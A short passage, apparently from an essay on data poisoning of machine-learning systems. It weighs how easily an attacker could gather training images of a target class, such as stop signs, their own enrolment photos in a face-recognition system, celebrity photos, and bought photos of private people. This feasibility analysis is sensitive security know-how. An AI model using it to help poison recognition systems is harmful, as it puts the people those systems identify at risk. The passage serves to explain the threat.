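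Pictures of a single class of traffic sign are easy to get, since one stop sign looks much like another, but an attacker would still need a way to get them into a manufacturer's training set. With face recognition, anyone can photograph themselves, and a user who enrols in a system that trains on its users' pictures supplies actual training records. Photographs of famous people are also easy to find. Photographs of private individuals are less certain to be available, but the Shanghai fraudsters were able to buy them.
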